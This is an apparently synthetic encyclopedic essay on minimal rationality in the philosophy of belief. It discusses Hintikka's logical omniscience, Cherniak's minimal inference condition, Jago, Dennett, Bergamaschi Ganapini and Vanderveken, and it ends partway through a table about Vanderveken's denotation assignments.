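# Minimal rationality: the logical commitments an agent needs to have beliefs and goals

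## What does it mean to say that every agent is committed to some logic?

Minimal rationality is the degree of logical competence that a finite agent, one with limited memory and time to think, needs in order to have beliefs and goals at all. Philosophers contrast it with ideal rationality, which would require fully consistent beliefs that include every logical consequence of what one believes. Nobody is ideally rational, since people contradict themselves and overlook things that follow from what they already think. Yet many philosophers hold that anything below some minimum level of logical competence would have no beliefs. Where that minimum lies matters for deciding whether a confused adult, an infant or a computer program has beliefs and goals.

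Suppose a woman knows that the pharmacy shuts at noon on Sundays and that today is Sunday, but sets out for the pharmacy at two. She has failed to put two beliefs together, but nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about the pharmacy. In *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*, Danilo Fraga Dantas calls a reasoner fully credulous if it believes every sentence in its language. Such a reasoner believes that the pharmacy is open, that the pharmacy is shut, and that there are no pharmacies. It is hard to see what it would do about a headache, or why the sentences it accepts should count as beliefs. Both the woman and the credulous reasoner fall short of ideal rationality, and the credulous reasoner surely falls much further short. Explaining this difference requires a theory of belief that allows for slightly irrational agents, which the best-known theory does not.

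An attitude is a mental state directed at a content. Someone who hopes that the train is late has the attitude of hoping, with the content that the train is late. Beliefs, desires and intentions are all attitudes. Daniel Vanderveken's *Formal semantics for propositional attitudes* ties each of them to a condition of satisfaction. On this account, a belief is satisfied if it is true and a desire if the desired thing comes about, and whoever has the attitude can in principle work out what would have to happen to satisfy it. A tautology is a content that is true however things stand, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", and a contradiction is one that is false however things stand, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". Beliefs are consistent when they could all be true together. Someone who believes that Ann is taller than Ben can consistently believe that Ben is taller than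 Carl, but not that Ben is taller than Ann. A set of beliefs is closed under a given kind of inference when it already contains whatever that inference yields from its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives an example of closure for knowledge, in which someone who knows that grass is green, and knows that this entails that grass is green or the sky is blue, also knows that grass is green or the sky is blue.

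### Hintikka's model

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats it as the foundational text of its field. The central idea is simple. Take all the ways the world could be, which logicians call possible worlds. An agent's beliefs divide them into the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes and the worlds that are not. Write Bel(a) for the set of worlds compatible with the beliefs of agent a. Then:

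a believes P if and only if P is true in every world in Bel(a).

The encyclopedia gives a small example about knowledge that works the same way for belief. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. It may or may not contain a hen, and it may or may not contain a dog, so there are four possible worlds. She hears clucking, so she discards the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she believes there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she has no belief about whether there is a dog.

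Let P be a necessary truth, one that is true in every possible world. Then P is true in every world in Bel(a), whatever Bel(a) contains, so agent a believes P. This holds even for tautologies too long for anyone to read. Zoe believes that there is a dog in the yard or there isn't, and she also believes every theorem of arithmetic.

Suppose next that a believes P, and that Q follows from P, so that Q is true in every world where P is true. P is true in every world in Bel(a), so Q is too. So a believes Q, however long the proof from P to Q is. The same holds for several premises. If a believes each of them, they are all true in every world in Bel(a), and so is whatever follows from them together. On this model, the woman on her way to the pharmacy believes that it is shut.

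Logicians call the combined result logical omniscience. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Rohit Parikh (2007) points out the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic knows all their theorems. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Mark Jago (2006) distinguishes seven closure conditions that go by that name. The strongest, closure under entailment, implies the other six. Some of the weaker ones look harmless (whoever knows "A and B" knows A), so a more modest theory might keep a few and drop the rest.

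Necessary falsehoods cause a worse problem. The woman miscalculates that six packets at 17 euros each will cost 112 euros. Six times 17 is 102 in every possible world, so her belief that it is 112 is true in none. But she can believe it only if it is true in every world in Bel(a), so Bel(a) must be empty. Any Q is then true in every world in Bel(a), because Bel(a) contains no world where Q could fail, which means she believes everything. The same happens if she believes both P and not-P.

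Vanderveken says that human agents in Hintikka's logic are either perfectly rational or totally irrational. If Bel(a) contains at least one world, the agent's beliefs are consistent and include all their own consequences. If it contains none, the agent is the fully credulous reasoner, who believes everything. A mistake need not be arithmetical to make an agent totally irrational. Vanderveken counts a person's parents among her essential properties, which she has in every possible circumstance, and he notes that some people are wrong about who their parents are. On Hintikka's model, those people would believe everything.

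On this model, anyone who believes a necessary falsehood believes every proposition. In his handout *possible world semantics*, Jeff Speaks reasons that since nobody believes every proposition, it follows from the model that nobody believes a necessary falsehood. This describes people no better, since anyone who has ever got a sum wrong is a counterexample. Logicians can also exclude agents who believe everything by adding an axiom known as D. For belief, it says that whoever believes P does not believe not-P, and it corresponds to the requirement that at least one world always be compatible with the agent's beliefs. But the axiom also excludes everyone who makes mistakes in arithmetic, leaving only perfect reasoners.

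### What the idealization is for

Hintikka never thought people were like this. In 1962 he wrote that a person may fail to see that one thing entails another, particularly when both are complicated, and in an essay from the 1970s, reprinted in Hintikka (1989), he called the assumption of omniscience obviously mistaken. There he proposed admitting "impossible possible worlds", which look possible to the agent but contain a hidden contradiction. That stops the derivation, because a world in which six times 17 is 112 can now stay in Bel(a). But someone then has to specify which impossible worlds count. If they all do, the model no longer excludes any pattern of belief, so it loses even the minimal requirements on belief along with omniscience.

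Most logicians have kept the original model and called it an idealization. Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who himself analyses belief in terms of possible worlds, has asked what the idealization is for.

Audrey Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares omniscient agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which are useless for studying some phenomena and appropriate for others. This seems a fair defence of epistemic logic in general. It doesn't help with minimal rationality, though, because the idealization removes the limits on an agent's reasoning that an account of minimal rationality has to include.

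Hintikka's own answer in 1962 was that the omniscient agent is one whom nobody could criticize in a certain way. If a man says that he knows p but doesn't know whether q, and someone shows him, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from p, it would be irrational of him to keep saying that he doesn't know whether q. Jago finds this answer either false or empty. Some arguments are too long for any physical creature to take in, and intuitionist logicians, who reject certain standard forms of inference, would refuse some of the arguments that Hintikka's logic permits. So the condition that the man would accept the argument has to be dropped. That leaves only the claim that a proof of q from p exists, which gives no reason to think that the logic has anything to do with knowledge.

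Dantas worries instead that a standard suited to an unlimited reasoner can be useless to a limited one. An infinitely fast reasoner with a procedure for checking answers can solve any problem by guessing at random and testing each guess, but a reasoner with limited time should not imitate this method.

Dantas shows that the model's standard of rationality becomes trivial if the model describes only what a person *implicitly* believes, meaning whatever follows from the beliefs she has stored. This reading avoids having to fit infinitely many tautologies into a finite memory, but by definition every reasoner implicitly believes whatever follows from its stored beliefs. Every reasoner whose stored beliefs do not entail everything therefore counts as maximally rational, even one with nothing in its memory.

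### Commitment without belief

The implicit reading contains an idea worth keeping, that people's beliefs commit them to more than they have considered. Vanderveken distinguishes this commitment from belief. He says that someone who believes that every man is mortal is committed to believing that Nebuchadnezzar is mortal, even if she has never heard of Nebuchadnezzar and so cannot have the second belief. Vanderveken calls this commitment weak, because it only means that nobody could believe that every man is mortal and at the same time believe that Nebuchadnezzar is not. A commitment is strong when the agent cannot have the first attitude without also having the second. For example, someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow thereby foresees rain tomorrow.

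Vanderveken's example assumes, without saying so, that Nebuchadnezzar is a man. Someone who knows the word only as the name of a fifteen-litre wine bottle can believe that all men are mortal and deny that a nebuchadnezzar is mortal, without being confused. So an agent's commitments must follow from her relevant beliefs taken together, and they depend on what she means by her words.

In the pharmacy example, this distinction lets us say that the woman was committed to the pharmacy's being shut but had not formed that belief. Hintikka's logic, read as a logic of commitment, describes her correctly until she does her sum. It then commits her to everything, and we can't use that to work out what she will or ought to think. Standard logic gives a similar result for contradictory beliefs without using possible worlds, so they are not the source of the problem. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and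 "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q, so P and not-P together imply everything. Logicians call a logic explosive if a contradiction implies everything, and paraconsistent if it does not. A usable notion of commitment probably needs a logic weaker than the standard one. Vanderveken offers a logic in which people can have necessarily false beliefs but cannot believe everything.

### Could not, or should not

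Vanderveken claims that nobody *could* believe both that every man is mortal and that Nebuchadnezzar is not, while Hintikka complained that the stubborn man *shouldn't* persist. These claims are easy to confuse because "committed" can mean either that an agent can't violate the logic or that it shouldn't.

A norm is a rule that beliefs and desires ought to obey, while a constitutive constraint is a condition that something must meet to count as a belief or a desire at all. Similarly, a weak last line makes a sonnet worse, but a poem of three lines isn't a sonnet. If people ought to put their beliefs together when it matters, the woman who set out for the pharmacy broke a norm. Those who deny that the credulous reasoner has any beliefs are claiming that it violates a constitutive constraint.

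A norm can hold however often it is violated, but a single violation by someone who really is a believer would refute a constitutive constraint. Defenders of such a constraint can always reply that the apparent violator doesn't really believe the thing, or doesn't understand the words. Sometimes the reply is correct, as it would be with the wine bottle. But if they give it every time, no evidence could ever count against them, so they need an independent account of what it takes to believe something. In his 1980s book *Minimal Rationality*, Christopher Cherniak seeks such an account in how agents act, and requires that an agent make some, but not all, of the inferences that would serve its goals.

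Constitutive constraints can also be positive or negative. A positive constraint requires agents to accept certain truths. Vanderveken, for example, holds that nobody can have a pure tautology in mind (roughly, a content that is true because of what its words mean) without knowing that it is necessarily true. A negative constraint requires agents never to accept certain falsehoods. Vanderveken also holds that nobody can believe or desire a pure contradiction, the negation of a pure tautology, but one can hold either view without the other. No positive constraint, however demanding, rules out the credulous reasoner, since it accepts every tautology, and no negative constraint rules out the reasoner with an empty memory, since it accepts no contradictions.

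The positive requirement is riskier to defend than the negative one, because an agent can break it just by considering a tautology without coming to believe it. To break the negative requirement, the agent would have to believe a contradiction.

The claim that every agent is committed to some logic could mean that a single logic binds all agents, or only that each agent has one. Jago's intuitionist and a colleague who accepts standard logic disagree about which inferences are valid, yet both plainly have beliefs. If one logic binds them both, either it is weak enough to leave out the inferences they dispute, or it binds them whichever logic they accept. About the weakest candidate for a shared commitment is the requirement Dantas uses to exclude the credulous reasoner, which is that at least one sentence does not follow from what the agent believes. How much this demands depends on what "follows"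 means. In standard logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, so the agent's beliefs must be completely consistent, and most people's are not. In a paraconsistent logic, the requirement demands very little. A reasoner with no opinions about trains could accept every sentence about pharmacies, along with the negation of each, and still meet it.

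## Why must anything with beliefs be able to reason?

A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing in front of a moving car is risking her life on assumptions about what the driver believes and wants. She assumes that he has seen her, that he doesn't want to kill anyone, and that he will put the two together and brake. People make such assumptions every day and are nearly always right. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, the article that preceded his book of the same name, argues that these assumptions make sense only if the driver can reason, though he needn't be very good at it.

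### Between no logic and all of it

Cherniak argues by elimination, beginning with the assent theory, on which an agent believes exactly the statements he would affirm. (Bertrand Russell once held a private version, in which a person believes something when it comes to mind with a feeling of assent.) Under this theory, the driver doesn't have to reason at all. He could affirm that a woman is in front of him, that he will hit her unless he brakes, and that he doesn't want to hit her, and still not brake. He could also affirm the opposite of each statement. The pedestrian could use his beliefs to predict what he would say if she asked him, but not whether he would brake. His actions couldn't show her that she was wrong about his beliefs either, because no action would fit them better than any other.

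At the other extreme is the ideal theory, which Cherniak finds, usually unstated, in most of the philosophy of his day. On this theory, an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would undertake every *apparently appropriate* action, meaning every action that would tend to satisfy his desires according to his own beliefs, true or false. A driver who once forgot to turn off his headlights overnight would then have no beliefs. A bigger problem than forgetfulness is that the agent would have to make every inference on which his choices depended. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When he wrote, mathematicians had wanted to know for more than two centuries whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and nobody took their failure to find out as a sign that they didn't accept the axioms.

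Hintikka's model requires even more, since it assumes that an agent believes all the consequences of his beliefs, useful or not. But no one meets even the ideal theory's requirements, because people have fixed limits on their memory and time to think. Cherniak calls this the "finitary predicament". A bigger brain wouldn't remove these limits. Even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would be unable to make some useful inferences.

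Cherniak disagrees with a common defense among economists, that perfect rationality is a harmless simplification like the perfectly elastic molecules in the physics of gases. He thinks it is more like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. When choosing the best action takes a hard deduction, people don't come close to choosing it and may do no better than chance. He suggests that theorists overlook how badly the idealization fits because they can't work out the best action in those cases either.

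Cherniak's minimal general rationality condition requires that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. He adds that the agent must not do too much that is inappropriate, because a creature acting at random will, given enough time, do something appropriate to any set of beliefs. The condition concerns what the agent would do, including in situations that never come up, so a creature can't satisfy it by a run of luck.

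To get from the condition on action to logic, Cherniak imagines someone who believes that if it rains the dam will break, and that it is raining. He also believes that he is standing below the dam and would drown if it broke, and he doesn't want to die. But he makes no inferences, so he never concludes that the dam will break. He might wander uphill on a whim, but his beliefs can't lead him to run away. If all his beliefs are like this, none of them affects what he does, and he fails the condition on action. Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, though not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. He calls this the minimal inference condition.

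Inferences in this sense don't have to be in words. If a small child wants her cup, thinks it is behind the chair and looks there, Cherniak counts her as having concluded that looking there is a good idea, provided the belief and the desire caused the action in the right way. Part of his conclusion is therefore true by definition, since anyone who acts for a reason counts as reasoning. The example of the man below the dam illustrates the part that is not true by definition, because he needs to combine two beliefs, neither of which would get him to move by itself.

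Someone can also make many inferences without making the ones that would keep him safe. From "it is raining", he might infer "it is raining and it is raining", then join that to "it is raining" again, and so on. Every step is valid and he could go on forever, but Cherniak denies that someone who reasoned only like this could have beliefs, because he can't pick inferences worth making. Cherniak therefore divides the minimal inference condition into two requirements, that the agent attempt some of the useful inferences and that he succeed in some of those he attempts.

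An agent can't always use reasoning to choose which inferences to make. He would first have to infer which inference to make, and before that he would have to infer that he should work this out, and so on without end. In many cases, then, something other than reasoning has to direct his attention to the right question. Cherniak suggests natural selection or a learned habit of thought. A believer therefore needs more than logical rules, because another valid rule wouldn't help an agent who already follows valid rules but can't select useful inferences.

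Cherniak treats consistency in the same way. A believer would eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arose among his beliefs, though not necessarily all. If he tolerated any number of them, then for each belief that might lead him to act, he could hold a contrary one and act on that instead. The pedestrian's beliefs would then not determine what she does, just as under the assent theory.

### Some inferences, but none in particular

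The minimal inference condition requires "some, but not necessarily all" of the appropriate inferences, and it doesn't specify any that every believer must make. Two creatures could both meet it without making any of the same inferences. Cherniak says that this makes belief a cluster concept. A believer may lack any one of the relevant abilities, except perhaps a core of very obvious ones, but can't lack them all. The condition also doesn't specify any truth that every believer must accept. Someone could meet it for a lifetime without ever thinking about a tautology, and few tautologies are useful for practical tasks such as building a dam.

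In the 1981 article, Cherniak leaves open whether there is a core of inferences that every agent must be able to make. The usual candidate is modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and P to Q. In other work from the same year, he goes further and says that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one is required. On his view, which inferences a creature finds easy depends on its psychology. Most people can easily get from "if it's a dog, it barks" to "if it doesn't bark, it's not a dog". They have more trouble getting from "there is someone such that, if she comes, everyone stays" to "if everyone comes, everyone stays", which is just as valid. Another kind of creature might find the second inference easy and be unable to make the first.

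*The Universality of Logic* defends the contrary thesis, that all rational creatures share certain logical abilities. If so, some rankings of inferences from easiest to hardest are impossible for any rational creature, and we can know this before studying its psychology.

I don't think — 

and Cherniak doesn't claim — that the elimination argument can settle this dispute. It excludes a believer who makes no useful inferences and a requirement to make all of them. "Modus ponens, plus a few others" lies between those extremes, and so does "any few". To show that modus ponens is dispensable, someone would have to describe a believer who gets by without it. Suppose the man below the dam stores his first belief as "either it won't rain or the dam will break". On seeing the rain, he rules out the first alternative and runs. He has escaped without using modus ponens, unless ruling out an alternative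 in this way just is modus ponens in another notation. Whether it is depends on how we count inferences, which Cherniak's argument leaves open.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already objected to the idea of a minimum. If the standard is lower than perfection, he wrote in "Intentional Systems" (1971), "what will guide our choice?" He asked why one set of consequences should be the right one for earthlings, or for ten-year-old girls. Cherniak answers that the believer's psychology guides it, in particular how hard she finds each inference and how her memory works. Suppose she believes that the landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet, and that she is playing it. If she has both beliefs in mind at once and still can't see that the landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong. If one of them has slipped her mind, she is merely forgetful. Failing to make an inference that would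 take longer than the universe has left doesn't count against her at all.

We can tell from this which failures matter most, but not how many of them an agent can have before it has no beliefs. Cherniak accepts that the boundary is vague but doesn't think the vagueness matters much. A host can warn a guest not to sit on an antique chair because it is fragile, without measuring how much weight it would bear.

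Cherniak also distinguishes the minimum from what a believer *ought* to infer. To be rational in practice, a person must make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for her and seem useful to her. That is a much higher standard than the minimum, but neither standard requires her to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Someone who tried to do so would waste her life on it, and Cherniak expects that she would not live long.

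### The cost of checking for consistency

In his 1986 book, Cherniak also draws on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. The problem here is checking that one's beliefs are consistent. For beliefs built out of simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not", the textbook method is a truth table. The table has a row for every combination of true and false the simple sentences could have, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row.

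A truth table for *n* independent simple sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so ten sentences give 1,024 rows. An ordinary person has far more than a hundred independent beliefs, but even a hundred give about 1.27 × 10³⁰ rows. A computer checking a trillion rows per second would need about 40 billion years for all of them, roughly three times the age of the universe, and each further sentence would double the time.

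Cleverer methods skip most of the rows. Whether any method can always avoid this explosion depends on a conjecture that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows only as some fixed power of their size, and NP is the class of problems for which it can *check* a proposed solution that fast. The conjecture is that some problems in NP are not in P. Testing beliefs of this simple kind for consistency is one of the hardest problems in NP, so if the conjecture is true, every general method will take impossibly long on some sets of beliefs. Once the beliefs also contain "every" and "some", no method works in all cases, however long it runs.

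These results are about the worst case, and they don't show that every finite agent contradicts itself. Programs now routinely test enormous formulas from industry in seconds, because those formulas have structure the programs can exploit. Cherniak also allows that an agent might be consistent without checking anything, by forming very few beliefs and forming them cautiously. But the results do make it very implausible that a finite agent with a normal range of opinions could *guarantee* its consistency, and faster hardware would hardly help. That is enough to reject the proposal that a believer must be able to remove any inconsistency that arises.

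### Is an illogical speaker just a badly translated one?

Philosophers had an older argument that believers must be logical. Suppose a linguist has translated a word in an unfamiliar language as "and". She then meets speakers who accept a sentence made of two parts joined by this word, but reject one of the parts. It would be more sensible for her to conclude that the word means "or" than that these people believe "A and B" but deny A. W. V. Quine made this a general policy, writing that "fair translation preserves logical laws". Donald Davidson applied it to attitudes as well as words. He held that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to someone without finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. He doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time.

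The linguist is right to suspect her translation, but her reasoning is about evidence, and flatly illogical people may still exist even if mistranslation is far more common. Similarly, a doctor who gets a reading of 30 degrees from a patient will probably try another thermometer, because faulty thermometers are more common than severe hypothermia, but she won't conclude that severe hypothermia never occurs.

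To conclude that nothing could have beliefs without being able to reason, one needs a further premise about what beliefs are, and Quine and Dennett each have one. As Jago explains in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Quine thought that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, only organisms with their physical make-up and behaviour, although in practice we can't do without talk of belief. Dennett thinks that belief is objective, but that one can discern it only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and confirm it only by that strategy's success. If having a belief is just being an organism that the best interpretation credits with that belief, then a rule for interpreters is also a condition on believers. This doesn't follow if beliefs are states in the head that exist whether or not anyone could make sense of them.

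Cherniak's own argument has a similar gap. His premises are about when it is useful to attribute beliefs, but his conclusion is about who has them. He can't close the gap as Dennett does, because he wants attributions of belief to be literally true and complains that Dennett reduces beliefs to useful myths. So someone could insist that the man below the dam really believes that it is raining but can't do anything with the belief. Cherniak's best reply is probably that by "belief" we mean whatever explains why the driver brakes, so a state that could never combine with others to produce an action wouldn't be a belief. He says that his conditions are too central to the theory of belief for a few apparent counterexamples to overturn, and that they are neither definitions nor ordinary generalizations about human psychology.

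Cherniak also appeals to ordinary practice, but the evidence there supports him less. Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, reports a study by Rose and colleagues (2017) of how people in different cultures and languages attribute beliefs. They found that people say someone believes what he sincerely asserts, regardless of what he does. This is close to the assent theory. When crossing the road, the same people presumably use more than drivers' assertions to predict what drivers will do, so Cherniak's point about prediction survives. But the everyday word "belief" may not always refer to the state that people use to predict behavior.

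Even if interpretation sets a condition on belief, it isn't the one that Quine's policy suggests. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man called Jones, who has proved at one point in a long derivation that *a* = *b* and at another that *b* = *c*. He will agree to either if asked, yet he wonders whether *a* = *c* and can't tell. Another man, Smith, wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, and holds a lighted match near the opening to see in. Smith isn't suicidal, and he knows both that flames ignite petrol, since he lights bonfires, and that the match has a flame, since he doesn't touch the tip.

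An interpreter could defend Smith's logic by denying that he had one of these beliefs, but she couldn't then explain the bonfires. Cherniak explains both cases by the way memory works. People can reason only with the few beliefs they have in mind at the moment. Jones didn't have both of his equations in mind, and Smith, who was looking for a light, thought of the match as a source of light and not as a way of starting fires. Scientists also miss connections between things they know. For at least ten years before the discovery of penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould left clear spots in their cultures and that a clear spot meant no bacteria were growing there. They didn't consider that the mould might be producing something that stopped the bacteria.

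So an error is evidence against an interpretation mainly when nobody can explain how the person came to make it. Smith's error has a good explanation, but the linguist can't explain how a whole community could accept "A and B" and reject A.

### Four cards

Jones and Smith failed to bring their beliefs together. A better test of the argument from interpretation would be a mistake that people make even with all the information they need in front of them. The best-known example comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical version, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

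The answer is the A and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless because any letter on its back would fit the rule. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4, and usually no more than about one in ten gets it right.

In "Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?" (1985), Stephen Stich took results like this seriously. He argued that how well people reason is an empirical question, and that philosophical reflection on what it takes to have beliefs can't guarantee that they reason well. It certainly seems wrong to say that people who choose the 4 have no beliefs about the cards. L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He reasoned that the standards psychologists use to mark the answers must rest on ordinary people's considered judgements about good reasoning, so ordinary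 people must have the underlying competence. Cohen thought they go wrong because something interferes with their performance, just as fluent speakers sometimes make slips of grammar.

Some results fit Cohen's view. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show a beer, a cola, an adult's age and a child's age, most people correctly check the beer and the child's age. They can evidently look for violations of a conditional rule in some settings. But the failure with letters and numbers is hard to call a slip, because nearly everyone fails in the same way. If Cohen counts every such failure as interference, we can't use his claim that people are competent to predict how they will reason.

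Minimal rationality doesn't require taking sides here. The participants understood the instructions and wanted to do what the experimenter asked. Most of them turned over the A, which makes sense only if they had worked out that an odd number on its back would break the rule. In Cherniak's terms, they made one useful inference and missed another that they make easily when the subject is beer. This refutes the ideal theory but not his. Refuting his would take someone who plainly had beliefs but made no useful inferences from them, and a reasoning experiment is unlikely to find such a person, because answering its question already requires some inference.

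### Starting from perfection

Dennett's account is the hardest to reconcile with these mistakes, because he recommends treating the agent as rational from the outset. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. He knows that people fall short of perfect rationality, but he recommends starting with that assumption and revising downwards as circumstances require.

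Jago is sympathetic to Dennett's approach but argues that nobody has explained how to do the revising. Suppose a student taking her first logic exam believes that she should answer the questions and give the answers she thinks are true. A perfect reasoner with those beliefs would get full marks. To predict the student's actual mark, we need some measure of how far she falls short of perfect reasoning.

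In the 1970s, Hintikka proposed grading reasoners by the complexity of the sentences they can handle. "Everyone has a friend who dislikes all his neighbours" has a depth of three because it contains three expressions of quantity ("everyone", "a friend", "all his neighbours"), each within the scope of the one before. An agent of competence *d* recognizes every logical truth up to depth *d* but may go wrong beyond it. Jago points out that sentences with no such expressions have a depth of zero. So on this measure even the least competent agent believes every tautology made with "and", "or" and "not", including those whose truth tables would take longer to write out than the universe will last. People also don't have one level of competence for everything. A mathematician who has worked for months on a theorem can reason much further about it than about anything else, and a logician can prove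 something difficult and then miss an easy corollary.

Jago also considers ranking beliefs by how many steps of reasoning separate them from experience, and discarding the most distant first. This ranking has the same problem with unevenness. It also requires us to know which steps the agent took, and we can't tell that from her beliefs alone. If she believes P, Q and "if P then Q", she may have inferred Q from the other two, or she may have already believed Q and inferred "if P then Q" from it, as standard logic allows.

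He proposes to build up instead. Start with the sentences that the agent's actions and stated opinions show her to accept, and add the everyday truths that her senses have given her. At this stage, credit her with no inferences. Then add conclusions one at a time, using whatever rules of inference she actually uses. Since there will usually be several conclusions that she could draw next, the result is a branching tree of possible lines of thought. Stop at the smallest number of steps, δ, that explains what she does. Jago then says that

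the agent believes φ if and only if some line of thought contains φ after δ steps.

For example, a woman thinks that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry. She sees black clouds and wants to stay dry. A couple of inferences explain why she takes an umbrella, and we needn't suppose that she believes every tautology or could settle an open problem in mathematics. If her reasoning is purely deductive, she would reach everything her starting beliefs commit her to by drawing every possible inference without limit. She actually believes more than she started with, but not all of those consequences.

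At first, this proposal has the fault that Jago found in Hintikka's, because δ is the same for every subject. He deals with this by ignoring lines of thought that wander off topic, such as one that goes from not wearing heels on icy days to the wrongness of murder. He also accepts the odd consequence that an agent can believe P and "if P then Q" without believing Q, if both appear at the last step counted. He compares this to drawing a line across colour patches that run gradually from red to orange, where any line separates two patches that look almost the same.

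Jago shows that two methods of downward revision fail, which leaves open whether another could work. But his discussion suggests a more general problem. To revise downwards correctly, we would need to know which inferences the agent can manage. Once we knew that, we could attribute those inferences to her directly, without starting from perfect rationality. Cherniak never starts there and uses perfect rationality only as an upper limit.

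Building up doesn't remove the need for a minimum, though. Jago's formal model allows δ to be zero, in which case the agent has beliefs but draws no conclusions from them, like the man below the dam. His first stage also uses the agent's actions as evidence of what she accepts. Taking an umbrella is evidence that a woman expects rain only if her actions depend to some extent on what she believes and wants, which is Cherniak's condition on action.

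### A minimum for each belief

Someone can meet all of Cherniak's conditions and still have a few attitudes that have no effect. Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses a man named Andrew, who seems convinced that people who clink glasses without looking each other in the eye will have seven years of bad sex. He has no evidence for this and admits he knows it is false. When someone forgets to make eye contact, he presumably doesn't expect this to happen, which raises the question of whether he believes it.

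Some philosophers think that sincere assertion is enough for belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini objects that they can't then distinguish believing something from imagining it, or from accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept at work that her client is innocent. Even sincere people are also often wrong about what they believe. Other philosophers count an attitude as a belief only if it mostly responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs and guides action. She thinks this excludes too many ordinary beliefs. She instead requires a belief to respond when the person detects an incoherence, and allows any amount of incoherence until then.

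Suppose the woman on her way to the pharmacy hears church bells and remembers that it is Sunday. She will turn round, or at least be annoyed with herself. If she noticed the conflict but walked calmly on, still expecting to buy her medicine, we would start to doubt that she believed the pharmacy was shut. A novelist, though, can comfortably imagine the same pharmacy open in one story and burnt down in another. Andrew is equally untroubled by his superstition, and Bergamaschi Ganapini concludes that it isn't a belief.

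She supports this with research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they notice that their attitudes conflict with each other or with their actions. In one 1963 experiment, children thought less of a toy after an adult told them they couldn't play with it. Adults avoid news that might contradict their opinions, and when they can't avoid it, they may dismiss it and become more confident than before. These people are restoring coherence, but often by making their beliefs fit the evidence less well. Her minimum therefore allows a lot of bad reasoning.

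Bergamaschi Ganapini claims that beliefs must respond to a detected conflict, but the experiments show only that they often do. Cherniak describes a case that is awkward for her claim, in which a person says that some of his beliefs are false. This is surely true, but it makes his beliefs inconsistent, since they can't all be true if some of them are false. He can see the inconsistency, yet most people in his position feel no distress and give up no beliefs. Bergamaschi Ganapini could reply that the pressure arises only when someone can see *which* beliefs conflict. That seems reasonable, but it limits her requirement to small and obvious conflicts.

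Her requirement also presupposes some of the ability that Cherniak was trying to describe. The woman has to infer that the pharmacy is shut before she can notice that her plans conflict with its being Sunday. A creature that made no inferences would hardly ever notice an incoherence, so its attitudes would almost never have to respond to one. The fully credulous reasoner could meet the requirement by never noticing its own contradictions.

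## Must an agent know every tautology it can think of?

Cherniak requires a believer to make some useful inferences, but he doesn't name any truth that it must accept. Vanderveken (2017), in *On the Intentionality and Imperfect but Minimal Rationality of Human Speakers*, borrows the term "minimal rationality" from him but requires much more. He holds that nobody can have an obvious tautology in mind without knowing for certain that it is necessarily true, so he calls human agents "minimally logically omniscient". Some tautologies are thousands of words long, so how much this requires of an agent depends on which ones count as obvious. In earlier papers he calls the obvious ones pure tautologies, and he defines them without reference to how easy they are to see.

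### Wrong about the facts, right about the words

A police chief investigating Smith's death can wonder whether his murderer is mad without knowing who the murderer is. Vanderveken uses this case in *Truth, Belief and Certainty in Epistemic Logic* to argue that people always think about things through concepts. The chief has no particular person in mind, only the concept of Smith's murderer, to which she applies the attribute of being mad. An elementary proposition applies one attribute, which is a property or a relation, to one or more concepts. Longer propositions combine elementary ones with "and", "or" and "not", which add no concepts or attributes.

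The chief can also think of people who might be the murderer. Vanderveken represents the possibilities with *possible denotation assignments*. An assignment pairs every concept with the person or thing that falls under it, if there is one, and every attribute with the things it applies to. It does this for every possible circumstance. One assignment, which he calls the real one, gets everything right. The others misplace some facts. Here are four that the chief might consider, three of them from his paper:

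| Smith's murderer, on this assignment | "Smith's murderer is mad" | "Smith's murderer is Julie" | "Smith's murderer is mad or not mad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, who is mad | true | false | true |
| Julie, who is mad | true | true | true |
| Julie, who is sane | false | true | true |
| nobody, since Smith had a heart attack | false | false | true |

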